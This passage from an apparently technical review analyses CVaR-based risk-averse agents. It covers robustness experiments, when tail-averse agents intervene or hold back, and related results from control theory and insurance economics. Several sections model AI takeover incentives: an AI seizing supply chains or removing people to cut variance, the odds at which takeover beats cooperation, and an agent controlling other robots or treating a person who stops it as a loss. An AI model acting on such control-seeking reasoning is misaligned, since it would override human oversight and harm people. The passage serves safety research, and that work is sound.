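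In their algorithm, though, the agent applies both measures again at every step. As with iterated CVaR, the caution can accumulate, in this case because the adversary can pick a different bad model at each step even though the true model never changes. The number of samples that their theorem shows to be sufficient also grows, since it contains the factor $1/(\alpha_1^2\alpha_2^2)$, where $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the two tail fractions. With both at 0.05, this factor is 160,000 times as large as it is for the mean.

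None of these methods protects against a possibility that every model in the collection excludes. For example, the prior over flooding rates helped only because someone had thought to include flooding in the models.

### Adding an explicit set of models

The agent can specify a set of models instead of a distribution over them, and minimise the worst CVaR that any model in the set gives. When the set limits each transition probability to $K$ times its nominal value, Ni and Lai propose reducing the problem to CVaR at $\alpha/K$, but this is correct only for one step. For $T$ steps, CVaR at $\alpha/K^T$ is an upper bound on the worst CVaR, though usually a very loose one.

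They also consider sets of models within a KL divergence of $\ln\kappa$ from the nominal one, and conclude that the problem is equivalent to minimising EVaR at level $\alpha/\kappa^{1/\alpha}$. The two can't be equivalent. When $\kappa = 1$, the set contains only the nominal model, so the answer should be CVaR at $\alpha$, but the formula gives EVaR at $\alpha$. For the robot's fast route at $\alpha = 0.05$, CVaR is 46 and EVaR is 86.7.

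Ni and Lai also propose letting the limit on the adversary vary by state and action. This addresses the tunnel problem directly, since an agent could allow larger errors where it has little data, but the adversary still can't make a zero probability positive. Their algorithm for this also becomes the refuted risk-level recursion when the limit is 1 everywhere, so their proof that it finds the best policy cannot be right in general.

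The experiments show paths and value maps on a grid, computed with the nominal model. They don't test the policies in a world that differs from that model, so they don't measure robustness.

### Obstacles that move

In 2015, Chow and colleagues tested how policies computed on one map perform when the obstacles move. A simulated vehicle crosses a grid of 64 by 53 cells with 80 obstacles. Each move costs 1, and 5% of moves go to a random neighbouring cell. Hitting an obstacle costs 40 and ends the run. They used the original map to compute one policy that minimises the mean cost and another that minimises its CVaR at $\alpha = 0.11$. Then they made 20 altered maps, in which each obstacle had a 50% chance of shifting to a neighbouring cell, and ran each policy 20 times on each map.

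| Policy | Failed runs out of 400 | Average cost of successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Minimises the mean | over 120 | 18.1 |
| Minimises CVaR, α = 0.11 | 5 | 18.9 |

The costs understate how much longer the safer route is. The start and the destination are 48 rows apart and each move costs 1, so a total of 18 must be a discounted sum. With the paper's discount factor of 0.95, even an endless route would have a total cost of only 20. The difference between 18.1 and 18.9 therefore corresponds to roughly ten extra moves on a route of about fifty.

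The result probably arises because the test error resembles the noise that the agent already planned for. A policy that keeps its distance from obstacles because a slip might push the vehicle into one is also safe when an obstacle is one cell closer than the model shows. The same policy would have no advantage if the map were wrong in an unrelated way. The likelihood-ratio guarantee doesn't explain the result. When an obstacle shifts, entering a cell that was empty in the model adds a loss of 40 and ends the run, which changes the loss function and produces trajectories that have probability zero in the model.

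The gap is large, but the evidence is otherwise thin. The 400 runs cover only 20 maps, and failures on the same map aren't independent. Chow and colleagues also compared CVaR only with the mean. A mean-minimising agent with a higher collision penalty would also keep further from obstacles, and they didn't test whether CVaR does better than that.

### Robots with different physics

Foffano and colleagues (2025) trained agents on low-reward trajectories generated by a diffusion model. They tested this method on five simulated control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, reaching for a target with an arm, and making a one-legged, two-legged or cheetah-like body run. They trained every agent for 1.5 million steps, then changed physical properties such as masses, friction, gravity or motor strength.

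The six baselines included two standard policy-gradient methods, PPO and TRPO, and a version of PPO with a CVaR constraint. Two others were built for robustness, one by training on randomly varied physics and the other, M2TD3, by training against the worst physics in a chosen range. The last, PolyGRAD, is the diffusion method to which Foffano and colleagues added steering towards bad trajectories.

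They report that their method matched or beat the baselines, including the two trained on varied physics, under most of the changes. The comparison with PolyGRAD is the most useful because the two methods are similar. On the two-legged walker, the new method scored 4,358 against PolyGRAD's 3,489 before any change in physics, so part of its lead afterwards may just reflect a better policy. The one-legged hopper gives clearer evidence, because PolyGRAD scored slightly higher there with the original physics (3,347 against 3,280) but fell behind when the physics changed.

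The method did less well under extreme changes. With a much heavier cart in the pole-balancing task, its performance fell, as did that of most other methods. Foffano and colleagues suspect that it rarely generates trajectories relevant to extreme physics, because its trajectories remain plausible under the original dynamics. The theory would predict this for an adversary that can only reweight. When they gave the model-free baselines twice as much training data, M2TD3 overtook their method on the walker with changed physics. Training their method took almost four days on a data-centre GPU, compared with about half an hour on a laptop for PPO.

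These gains are hard to attribute to the CVaR objective itself. The generated trajectories are only ten steps long, while a full pole-balancing episode lasts 1,000 steps. The adversary's budget therefore resets with each trajectory, and the agent isn't minimising the static CVaR of the whole episode. The baseline with an explicit CVaR constraint scored below plain PPO on four of the five tasks under the original physics, though mostly by less than the noise between runs. PPO and TRPO, which have no protection against model error, were surprisingly stable when the physics changed.

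### Coins, stock and options

Han and colleagues used much smaller problems, which show how caution affects individual decisions. In one, the agent sees how many of ten coins landed heads and may bet 1 on whether the next toss will have more heads or fewer. A tie loses the bet. Each coin lands heads 60% of the time. An agent that minimises the mean cost declines to bet only after exactly six heads. With iterated CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$, it declines after five, six or seven. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the paper's table and text are inconsistent about where the agent still bets, but applying the rule by hand shows that it declines after four to eight heads.

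In the other problem, the agent manages stock, and daily demand ranges from 0 to 10 units. An order has a fixed cost of 3, each unit left over costs 1, and each unit of unmet demand costs 2. Every version of the agent restocks to 8 units when it orders. The agent that minimises mean cost orders once stock falls to 2, while the agent that minimises iterated CVaR orders at 4 when $\alpha = 0.5$ and at 5 when $\alpha = 0.2$. Caution therefore makes the agent act sooner here, although it makes the agent do less in the coin game.

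In the robustness experiments, agents trained for 2,000 steps, and every 100 steps their current policy was tested in changed worlds, with a heads probability between 0.3 and 0.9 or demand tilted towards high or low values. The worst result in each range of changes was averaged over 50 repetitions. Agents that applied CVaR at 0.6 over their uncertainty about the model had lower worst-case losses than agents that averaged over that uncertainty. For most of training, they also did better than ordinary Q-learning and an earlier iterated-CVaR method. Two robust Q-learning methods had an advantage only when the change matched the size of error they had assumed. Under the largest changes in the coin game, all the methods performed about equally badly.

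This protection weakens as the agent collects data. Its distribution over models narrows to the training world, and Han and colleagues prove that the policy approaches the one that is optimal there. They suggest stopping training early. CVaR over a posterior thus protects an agent that has seen too little of a fixed world, but it gives no lasting protection against a world that changes after training, because more data from the old world only make the agent more confident in its model of that world.

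They also ran a backtest on real prices, in which the agent had sold a one-year call option on a Chinese stock index and adjusted its hedge every month.

| Method | Loss, CSI 300 option | Loss, SSE 50 option |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over models | 95.62 | 98.95 |
| CVaR over models | 401.23 | 189.86 |
| Standard Black–Scholes hedge | 454.86 | 253.25 |

Averaging over models did much better than CVaR. This is only weak evidence against CVaR, because both options cover nearly the same twelve months in the same country, and CVaR, like insurance, can look wasteful in any year without a disaster. For the same reason, the result isn't evidence that the CVaR version is more robust.

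### What the agents could change

In all these tests the agent can change its own exposure to a hazard, but it can't change the hazard:

| Test | What the agent can do | What it cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | Take a wider route | Where the obstacles are |
| Control tasks | Move its body differently | Gravity, friction and masses |
| Coin game | Decline to bet | The coins |
| Stockroom | Restock sooner | Demand |
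| Option hedging | Hold more or less of the index | Prices |

On the grid and in the coin game, the gains come from staying away from danger. In the stockroom, the agent does a little more than that, because it spends money in advance to build a buffer against a bad day, but customers still arrive as before. None of these worlds includes an action like clearing an obstacle or making customers order ahead, though some experiments on agents that learn to stabilise their surroundings do include such actions.

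The results therefore don't show whether a tail-averse agent would rather avoid a danger or remove it. The grid would be easy to adapt to test this by letting Chow and colleagues' vehicle remove an obstacle in exchange for a penalty. The experimenter could vary the penalty and count how often agents with different $\alpha$ choose removal. The altered maps would then need a new kind of error, in which removal sometimes fails. If removal always worked in the agent's model, the cleared path would look as safe as the tunnel did, and no choice of $\alpha$ would make the agent allow for a failure.

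## When does an agent that fears bad outcomes intervene, and when does it hold back?

None of the agents in those experiments could remove a hazard, but suppose the delivery robot can. It can give up some reward to gate the loading dock, clear the floor and keep other vehicles out of the way, so that every trip by the fast route goes smoothly. It can still take the slow route instead. The calculations that follow are our own unless we name a source.

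### Avoiding randomness or removing it

CVaR's adversary can only reweight random outcomes, so it can't change anything at a step where the agent's action always leads to the same next state. The agent can therefore limit the adversary's influence by avoiding randomness or by removing it.

The slow route has a loss of 4 on every trip. If the gate and the clearing work add 4 to the loss per trip, the cleared fast route also has a loss of 4 on every trip. CVaR depends only on the distribution of losses, so the agent is indifferent between taking the slow route and reorganising the warehouse to clear the fast one. If the gate and the clearing work add only 3.9 per trip, the agent reorganises the warehouse.

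These two options also have the same mean loss, but an agent that minimises the mean puts no value on certainty. Suppose a contractor offers to replace the random loss on the uncleared fast route with a constant loss equal to its mean, 2.8. That agent would pay nothing for this. If there were no other route, a tail-averse agent with $\alpha = 0.05$ would pay up to 43.2, the difference between the CVaR of 46 and the mean. With the slow route available at a loss of 4, it will pay at most 1.2, so a low-loss way to avoid a hazard limits what the agent will spend on controlling it.

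Removing one hazard may achieve little if others remain, because an adversary with a single budget can use it on those instead. Suppose two independent accidents each have a 5% chance of happening and a loss of 100. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the CVaR of the total loss is 105. Removing one accident lowers it to 100, so the agent would accept a certain loss of only up to 5 to do so. Removing the other as well lowers it to 0, so the agent would accept a further loss of up to 100 for that. If the accidents happen at separate steps, an agent that minimises iterated CVaR would accept a loss of up to 100 to remove either one alone, because its adversary gets a new budget at every step.

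### The price of control

Take a single loss $L$ that happens with probability $p$. If $p$ is at most $\alpha$, the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes contains every case of the loss and some cases without it, so the average is $pL/\alpha$. If $p$ is larger, the tail contains nothing but losses, and the average is $L$. Therefore

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \min\Big\{\frac{p}{\alpha},\,1\Big\}\,L.$$

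Chong (2026), in *Strategic Risk Reduction*, gives the same formula, with $\alpha$ as the confidence level instead of the tail fraction. A certain payment adds exactly its own amount to CVaR, so the formula also gives the most that a tail-averse agent would pay to remove the loss completely. An agent that minimises the mean would pay at most $pL$. For a loss of 100 and $\alpha = 0.05$, the two compare as follows:

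| Chance of the loss | Mean-minimising agent pays up to | Tail-averse agent pays up to | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 2 | 20 |
| 1% | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 5% | 5 | 100 | 20 |
| 20% | 20 | 100 | 5 |
| 50% | 50 | 100 | 2 |

The tail-averse agent will give up $1/\alpha$ times as much reward as a risk-neutral agent would to prevent a loss whose probability $p$ is at most $\alpha$. For more likely losses the ratio is $1/p$, which falls towards 1 as the loss becomes certain.

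Incomplete protection can be worth nothing to the tail-averse agent. Suppose a better gate would cut the chance of losing 100 from 20% to 5%. The mean-minimising agent would pay up to 15 for it, but the tail-averse agent would pay nothing, because the worst 5% of outcomes consists entirely of losses with or without the gate. If the gate cut the chance to 1% instead, the tail-averse agent would pay up to 80 and the mean-minimising agent up to 19. In general, protection that leaves the chance of loss $p$ at or above $\alpha$ doesn't change CVaR. Chong similarly proves that an agent that can choose any amount of protection, at a steadily rising price, spends nothing on it if even the best protection leaves $p$ above $\alpha$.

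Lowering $\alpha$ can make an agent pay less for protection, even though Godbout and Durand describe a lower $\alpha$ as making it more cautious. If a safety measure cuts the chance of losing 100 from 4% to 2%, the agent would pay up to 2 for it at $\alpha = 1$, 20 at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 50 at $\alpha = 0.04$. Below $\alpha = 0.04$, the most it would pay falls, to 33 at $\alpha = 0.03$ and to nothing at $\alpha = 0.02$.

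Economists know a similar result for expected utility. Gollier, Hammitt and Treich (2013), in *Risk and Choice*, recount how Dionne and Eeckhoudt showed in 1985 that a more risk-averse person may spend less on preventing a loss. Prevention costs money even when it fails, so it makes the worst outcome slightly worse. The agent with $\alpha = 0.02$ refuses the safety measure for the same reason. Its tail contains only cases where the measure fails and the agent would bear both the loss and the cost of the measure.

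### Rarer losses or smaller ones

Economists use two terms from a 1972 paper by Ehrlich and Becker: self-protection is spending that lowers the chance of a loss, and self-insurance is spending that lowers its size. Chong gives examples from computer security, where firewalls and staff training make a breach less likely, and backups make it less damaging. For the robot, a gate at the loading dock would be self-protection, and a thick mat below the dock would be self-insurance.

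A tail-averse agent may value spending to make a loss less likely very differently from spending to make it smaller. Suppose the loss is 100, its chance is 20%, and $\alpha = 0.05$. The agent treats the loss as certain whether its chance is 20% or 10%, so it would pay nothing to halve the chance but up to 50 to halve the size. A mean-minimising agent would pay up to 10 for either. The tail-averse agent may therefore do nothing about the cause of a frequent accident while spending heavily to limit the damage. If the chance is only 1%, the tail-averse agent would pay up to 10 for either reduction, and the mean-minimising agent would pay up to 0.5.

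In *Self‐Insurance, Self‐Protection, and Saving*, Hofmann and Peter (2016) found a related asymmetry for people with concave utility who can also save. More risk-averse people always do more to reduce the size of a loss, but they do more to reduce its probability only if the loss is unlikely enough.

In Chong's model, an agent that minimises VaR never needs to spend on both lowering the chance of a loss and reducing its size. It may do best to lower the chance to exactly $\alpha$ and leave the size of the loss unchanged, because VaR is then 0. An agent that minimises CVaR can have reason to do both. For rare losses, though, CVaR contains the product $pL$ of the chance and the loss, so reducing either one makes it less worthwhile to reduce the other. Spending on one then encourages spending on the other only if it makes the other much cheaper, and the saving has to be larger when $\alpha$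 is small.

CVaR and exponential utility also differ in how they weigh mitigation against prevention. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), which proposes training AI systems to have exponential utility (CARA), argues that such systems would care almost as much about mitigating a catastrophe as about preventing it. In one example, an agent has $a = 0.01$, a catastrophe causes a loss of 2,000 units, and mitigation recovers 394 of them. Each further unit of loss lowers the agent's utility more than the last, so recovering those 394 units removes about 98% of the utility loss.

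By contrast, CVaR is proportional to the loss when a catastrophe is rarer than $\alpha$, so recovering 394 units out of 2,000 is worth only about 20% as much as prevention. The CVaR agent therefore prefers a 25% chance of full prevention to guaranteed mitigation, while the CARA agent takes the mitigation.

### When holding back has the better tail

So far the intervention itself has been safe. Now suppose that doing nothing leads to a certain loss of 10, while intervening usually leads to no loss but has a 5% chance of a loss of 100.

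| | Mean | CVaR at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 10 |
| Intervene | 5 | 50 |

An agent that minimises the mean intervenes, but the tail-averse agent holds back at any $\alpha$ below 0.5. If we swap the two actions' costs, so that intervening costs 10 for certain and doing nothing has a 5% chance of costing 100, the tail-averse agent intervenes and the mean-minimising agent holds back.

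A tail-averse agent therefore has no general preference for action or for inaction. It compares the tail of acting with the tail of not acting. Let intervening cost $c$ for certain and, with probability $f$, fail and cost a further $M$. Let waiting cost $b$ for certain and, with probability $p$, a further $L$. If $f$ and $p$ are both at most $\alpha$, the agent intervenes when

$$c + \frac{fM}{\alpha} < b + \frac{pL}{\alpha}, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \alpha c + fM < \alpha b + pL.$$

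An agent that minimises the mean would use the same inequality without the two factors of $\alpha$. For rare losses, tail aversion therefore has the same effect as putting less weight on guaranteed losses. At $\alpha = 0.05$, a guaranteed loss of 20 counts the same as a 1% chance of losing 100. This makes the agent more willing to intervene when intervention brings a known loss but removes the risk of a rare disaster, and more willing to hold back when inaction brings the known loss and intervention could go badly wrong.

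### The argument from variance

The published argument closest to the removal mechanism concerns variance. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines an AI whose task is to keep a factory's output $v$ at 15 widgets. This target is modest, so the AI might seem to have little reason to seek control of anything. But if its utility is $-(v-15)^2$ and random events affect production, its expected utility is

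$$-\text{var}(v) - \big(E[v]-15\big)^2.$$

The AI can make the second term zero by doing its job. To improve the first, it has to reduce the variance of output, perhaps to an unusually low level. The post suggests that the AI might do this by building excess capacity, taking control of its supply chains and removing people who could get in the way. Any utility function that peaks at 15 penalises spread around that value, so the argument doesn't depend on the quadratic form.

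The argument shows that control has a benefit, but it leaves out the chance that an attempt to gain control fails. Suppose output normally has a variance of 4. Taking over the suppliers would reduce this to zero if it worked, but would stop production if it didn't, giving a squared deviation of 225. An AI that minimises the expected squared deviation gains from the attempt only if the chance of failure is below $4/225$, or about 1.8%. If it minimises the CVaR of the squared deviation at $\alpha = 0.05$ instead, and the fluctuations are normally distributed, the limit falls to about 0.5%. This is because CVaR increases the weight on failure by more than it increases the benefit of removing the fluctuations.

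Forethought makes a similar point about CARA. A successful takeover would protect an AI from unpredictable human decisions, but a failed attempt would leave it exposed to them. In Forethought's example, the AI has a 50% chance of succeeding and a 51% chance of receiving a payment if it cooperates. Adding any amount of independent noise to every outcome except a successful takeover raises the payment needed for cooperation by less than 0.1%. This calculation relies on exponential utility, so it doesn't carry over directly to CVaR.

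One reader of the LessWrong post replied that almost any goal gives an AI some reason to reduce variance, because a rival with different goals might take over first. They asked whether the AI could prevent that without taking over itself. A dangerous rival adds bad outcomes to the tail for inaction, so the case for intervening depends on how large that risk is.

### What tips the balance

In the example where doing nothing costs 10, the tail-averse agent at $\alpha = 0.1$ intervenes only if the chance of failure is below 1%, while the mean-minimising agent intervenes if it is below 10%. Unreliable controls therefore deter the tail-averse agent more than the mean-minimising one, provided its model includes the chance of failure.

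Perfect control may also be impossible at any finite cost. *Self-protection and insurance demand with convex premium principles* (2024) assumes that complete prevention would require infinite effort and infinite spending. Suppose a loss of 100 starts with a 5% chance, and each unit of spending halves that chance. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the tail-averse agent spends about 6.1 and leaves a chance of 0.07%. The mean-minimising agent spends about 1.8 and leaves 1.4%. The tail-averse agent would pay 20 times as much as the mean-minimising agent to remove the loss outright, but under these diminishing returns it spends only 3.4 times as much.

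Whether inaction is safe depends on the agent's job. If the robot can stay parked at no loss, the CVaR of doing nothing is 0, and no intervention that incurs a loss can improve on it. But an agent that operates a dam cannot avoid risk by doing nothing, because keeping the gates shut during a storm can lead to large losses in the worst cases.

A longer horizon gives a hazard more chances to strike. Suppose a fault has a 0.1% chance of occurring at each step, and its first occurrence ends the run with a loss of 100. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the agent would pay up to these amounts at the start for a permanent reduction:

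| Steps in the run | Halve the hazard | Cut it to a tenth | Remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 17.9 | 19.9 |
| 100 | 2.4 | 80.1 | 100 |
| 200 | 0 | 60.4 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

On short runs, removing part of the hazard gives nearly the same fraction of the benefit of removing all of it. On long runs, the chance of at least one fault stays above $\alpha$ unless the agent removes almost all of the hazard, so only near-complete control has any value, which is the opposite of what one might want from a cautious agent. This pattern depends on the loss happening only once. If the fault can recur and each occurrence causes a loss of 100, halving the hazard lowers the CVaR over 1,000 steps from about 350 to about 230.

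Finally, the agent responds only to events included in its loss. Suppose other robots drive off the loading dock on 3% of days, with a loss of 100 each time. If the agent's loss includes only its own accidents, it can park and have a CVaR of 0. If its loss includes every accident in the warehouse, parking has a CVaR of 60 at $\alpha = 0.05$, and the agent would accept a fixed loss of up to 60 to prevent these accidents by gating the dock or taking control of the other robots. The wider loss covers more harm but gives the agent a reason to control more of the warehouse.

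Leaving events out of the loss can encourage intervention too. If an agent's loss includes falls but not fires, a gate that blocks a fire exit looks safe to it. Another reader of *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* asked why an objective shouldn't include every variable that people care about. The answer in the thread was that nobody yet knows how to write all of them down in mathematics or code. A simple loss can also cover more than its designer intended. If a delivery robot's loss counts every delivery that fails to arrive, a person who stops the robot causes a loss.

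## What do control theory, economics and learning experiments show about caution and intervention?

Long before reinforcement learning researchers adopted CVaR, control engineers and economists asked whether fear of bad outcomes leads to more or less intervention. They mostly used exponential utility or a pure worst-case criterion, but several of their results still hold when reworked for CVaR. More recently, researchers have trained agents to make their surroundings predictable, and some of these agents learned to stop or destroy whatever moved.

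### Correcting harder

Take a drone that should stay on a straight path. Its state $x$ is its distance from the path. The drone makes a correction $u$, a gust $w$ moves it at random, and the loss counts both the effort and the distance that remains:

$$x' = x + u + w, \qquad Z = u^2 + (x')^2.$$

Gusts are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The mean loss is $u^2 + (x+u)^2 + 1$, so an agent that minimises the mean sets $u = -x/2$. The fraction it corrects, here 1/2, is the gain. The gusts add 1 to the mean loss whatever the agent does, so they don't affect the gain.

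In 1973 David Jacobson solved this kind of problem for an agent that minimises $E[e^{\theta Z/2}]$, which is exponential utility with $a = \theta/2$. Peter Whittle later extended the theory to agents that observe the state imperfectly. As *Regret Bounds for Episodic Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2024) recounts, Jacobson's best correction is still proportional to the deviation. Suppose $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t$, the gusts have variance $\sigma^2$, and each step adds a loss of $Ru_t^2 + Qx_{t+1}^2$. Then

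$$u_t = -\frac{AB\tilde P_{t+1}}{R + B^2\tilde P_{t+1}}\,x_t, \qquad \tilde P_{t+1} = \frac{P_{t+1}}{1-\theta\sigma^2 P_{t+1}}.$$

Here $P_{t+1}$ is the loss per squared unit of deviation at the next step, including the later losses that the deviation causes. At the last step $P$ equals $Q$, and the agent computes the earlier values backwards from there using $P_t = Q + A^2R\tilde P_{t+1}/(R + B^2\tilde P_{t+1})$.

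Risk aversion affects the gain only by replacing $P$ with the larger $\tilde P$, as if deviations were penalized more heavily, and this raises the gain. With all coefficients equal to 1 and a single step, the gain is $1/(2-\theta)$, which rises from 1/2 at $\theta = 0$ to 2/3 at $\theta = 0.5$.

Exponential utility is equivalent to facing an adversary who pays to distort the model, and here the adversary's move is easy to see. *On the Convergence of the Iterative Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Algorithm* (2019) gives the general form of the game. In the one-step example, the adversary picks the gust to maximise

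$$u^2 + (x+u+w)^2 - \frac{w^2}{\theta}.$$

From $x = 3$ at $\theta = 0.5$, the agent corrects by 2, and the adversary pushes the drone from 1 back out to 2. If the agent had corrected by only 1.5, the adversary would have pushed the drone from 1.5 to 3. A gust does more damage when the drone is farther off course, because the loss grows with the square of the distance. A push of 1 adds 3 to the squared distance if the drone starts at 1, and 7 if it starts at 3. The agent therefore puts more effort into staying close to the path.

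In 1988 Keith Glover and John Doyle connected exponential-cost control to H∞ control, a worst-case method that assumes nothing about the probabilities of gusts. If the system starts at zero, H∞ control limits the total loss to a fixed multiple of the total squared size of the gusts, for any sequence of gusts. For the exponential-cost controller, that multiple is $1/\theta$ when gusts have unit variance.

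### Where exponential control breaks down

In the one-step example, the expectation is infinite for every correction once $\theta$ reaches 1. The adversary's payment $w^2/\theta$ then no longer outweighs the damage from a larger gust, so it pushes without limit. *Risk-sensitive control for a class of diffusions with jumps* (2019) gives the usual name for this, breakdown. Past that point every policy has the same infinite score, and the objective gives the agent no guidance. Breakdown comes sooner on longer runs:

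| Steps in the run | First gain, θ = 0 | First gain, θ = 0.5 | Breakdown at θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.909 | 0.586 |
| 3 | 0.615 | 0.977 | 0.519 |
| Limit for long runs | 0.618 | 1 | 0.5 |

On a long run at $\theta = 0.5$, the agent cancels almost the whole deviation at once, whatever the effort costs.

An agent can be more risk-averse before its objective stops being well defined if its controls are more powerful or the penalty on effort is smaller. For a continuous-time version of the problem, *Risk Sensitive, Nonlinear Optimal Control* (2015) gives a condition that guarantees a solution. In one dimension, the squared effect of the control divided by the penalty on effort must be at least the risk parameter times the noise variance.

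When one control affects several variables, risk aversion can weaken the response to some of them. Suppose a single correction moves two deviations by the same amount, but gusts disturb only the first. With unit coefficients and one step, the mean-minimising agent's correction is a third of the first deviation plus a third of the second. At $\theta = 0.5$, the risk-averse agent's correction is half of the first plus a quarter of the second, because it gives more weight to the variable that gusts can make worse.

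*Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Covariance Steering* (2026) extends the theory by requiring the state to reach a prescribed covariance, and finds that the best policy is still linear in the state.

### The same drone under CVaR

Now suppose the drone is 3 units from its path and gusts of +1 and −1 are equally likely. At $\alpha = 1/2$, the worst half of outcomes is the gust that pushes the drone further out, so the agent minimises $u^2 + (4+u)^2$ and moves the drone 2 units back toward the path.

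| Correction | Loss, gust −1 | Loss, gust +1 | Mean | CVaR, α = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 8.5 | 5.5 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 8 |

CVaR also makes the agent correct harder, but the extra correction doesn't grow with the deviation. From any $x$ of at least 1, the mean-minimising agent corrects by $x/2$ and the tail-averse agent by $(x+1)/2$. At a distance of 100, they correct by 50 and 50.5. With normally distributed gusts, CVaR at this level would add about 0.4 to the correction at that distance, while an agent with exponential utility at $\theta = 0.5$ would correct by 66.7. The exponential adversary pushes harder the further out the drone is, but the CVaR adversary can only reweight gusts within its cap. The cap also keeps CVaR from breaking down here, because when losses are never negative, CVaR is at most the mean divided by $\alpha$.

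### When the policy itself is uncertain

The drone's corrections always did what the agent expected. In 1967 the economist William Brainard studied a policymaker who can't rely on that. Barlevy (2009), in *Policymaking under uncertainty*, writes the problem as

$$y = x - (k+\varepsilon)r.$$

Here $x$ is how far inflation would miss its target without a response, $r$ is the response, such as a rise in interest rates, and $y$ is the miss that remains. The policymaker expects each unit of response to remove $k$ units of the miss, but the true effect differs by a random $\varepsilon$ with variance $\sigma_k^2$. The response with the lowest expected value of $y^2$ is

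$$r = \frac{x}{k + \sigma_k^2/k}.$$

If $x = 3$ and the effect is known to be 1, the policymaker sets $r = 3$ and hits the target. If the effect is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, the best response is 2.4. Uncertainty about the effect adds $r^2\sigma_k^2$ to the variance of the outcome, so a stronger response is riskier. A random shock that the response can't influence doesn't change the best $r$, just as the gusts made no difference to the mean-minimising drone.

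Economists call this muted response gradualism. In a Bank of France working paper, Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2023) observe that central banks often respond less strongly or more slowly when they are uncertain.

It might seem that a policymaker who fears the tail would do even less. Barlevy works out the pure worst case for a policymaker who knows only the range of possible effects. If every effect in the range is positive, the best response is $x$ divided by the midpoint of the range. If the effect might be negative, so that policy could backfire, the best response is 0. With two equally likely effects, CVaR at $\alpha = 1/2$ gives the same answers:

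| Possible effects | Minimises the mean | Minimises CVaR, α = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 or 1.5 | 2.4 | 3 |
| −0.5 or 2.5 | 0.92 | 0 |

When each unit of response has an effect of either 0.5 or 1.5, the tail-averse policymaker responds more strongly than the mean-minimising one. The mean-minimising response of 2.4 falls short by 1.8 if policy turns out weak and overshoots by 0.6 if it turns out strong. The tail-averse response of 3 misses by 1.5 in either case, so its worst miss is smaller. When policy might backfire, the tail-averse policymaker does nothing, while the mean-minimising one still responds.

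The worst-case response drops abruptly from 3 to 0 when the range of possible effects widens from between 0.01 and 1.99 to between −0.01 and 2.01. Yet with the narrower range, a response of 3 lowers the worst miss only from 3 to 2.97. Barlevy sees this as a reasonable objection to worst-case rules, since the policymaker may give up a lot in most scenarios for a tiny gain in one.

Some early papers on robust monetary policy reached the opposite conclusion to Brainard's, that policymakers should respond more strongly. In a 1999 paper, Thomas Sargent studied shocks that may persist. In Barlevy's simplified version, each shock carries over a fraction $\rho$ of the last one, and the policymaker offsets a fraction $a$ of the last shock. Suppose $\rho$ lies between 0.5 and 0.9. If the policymaker offsets the midpoint, 0.7, underreaction adds 0.21 to the average loss when $\rho$ is 0.9, while overreaction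 adds only 0.05 when $\rho$ is 0.5 (in units of the variance of new shocks). Mistakes add more to the loss when shocks are more persistent, because those shocks build up. The policy that minimizes the worst-case loss therefore offsets 0.77, more than the midpoint.

A policymaker who gives 0.5 and 0.9 even odds and minimises the expected loss offsets 0.82, more than the worst-case policymaker does, so the strong response here doesn't come from pessimism. Ulf Söderström, also using expected losses, found in 2002 that a central bank unsure how persistent inflation is may do best to respond strongly, because doing so makes future inflation less uncertain.

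Marc Giannoni's 2002 result has a different source. In Barlevy's version, the policymaker wants to keep both inflation and output near target after a shock that pushes up inflation, but doesn't know how much output it must give up to bring inflation back. If giving up one unit of output lowers inflation by one unit and both targets matter equally, the policymaker lets inflation rise by half the shock. If giving up a unit of output might lower inflation by anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 units, a policymaker planning for the worst case assumes 0.5 and lets inflation rise by 0.8 of the shock. Barlevy counts this as aggressive because it protects output more, but the policymaker is also doing less about inflation, so whether a policy looks cautious can depend on which variable one considers.

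Barlevy concludes that whether uncertainty makes policy more cautious or more aggressive depends on asymmetries in the problem, which can matter as much as the choice between minimizing expected losses and minimizing worst-case losses. In a speech published by the Federal Reserve (2024), one of its officials said that gradualism is appropriate in many circumstances but that uncertainty doesn't always justify it.

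### Paying for prevention that may fail

Insurance economists study the same choice when they ask how much people spend on self-protection. In Ehrlich and Becker's 1972 model, a person with wealth $w_0$ spends $e$ to bring the chance of losing $\ell$ down to $p(e)$, and maximises

$$p(e)\,u(w_0 - e - \ell) + \big(1-p(e)\big)\,u(w_0 - e).$$

A more risk-averse person doesn't necessarily spend more on prevention, $e$, because they also pay $e$ when prevention fails, which is when money matters most to them. Self-insurance, which reduces the size of the loss instead, pays off exactly when the loss happens, so it avoids this problem. *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion* (Dionne and Eeckhoudt, 1984) drew this contrast and started a large literature on it.

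*The economics of self-protection* (Peter, 2024) gives an example that isolates the effect. A person with 200 has a 65% chance of losing 100, and can spend 30 to cut that chance to 35%. The spending changes neither the mean nor the variance of final wealth, but it lowers the worst outcome from 100 to 70 and skews the distribution towards bad outcomes instead of good ones. Everyone whose utility function has a positive third derivative, including every agent with CARA utility, turns the offer down.

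CVaR gives a less uniform answer. Counting the 30 as part of the loss, the scores are:

| Tail fraction α | Do nothing | Spend 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 65 |
| 0.65 | 100 | 83.8 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.35 or less | 100 | 130 |

A mildly tail-averse agent accepts the offer, but one with $\alpha$ below 0.5 refuses it, because its tail would consist mostly of failed prevention.

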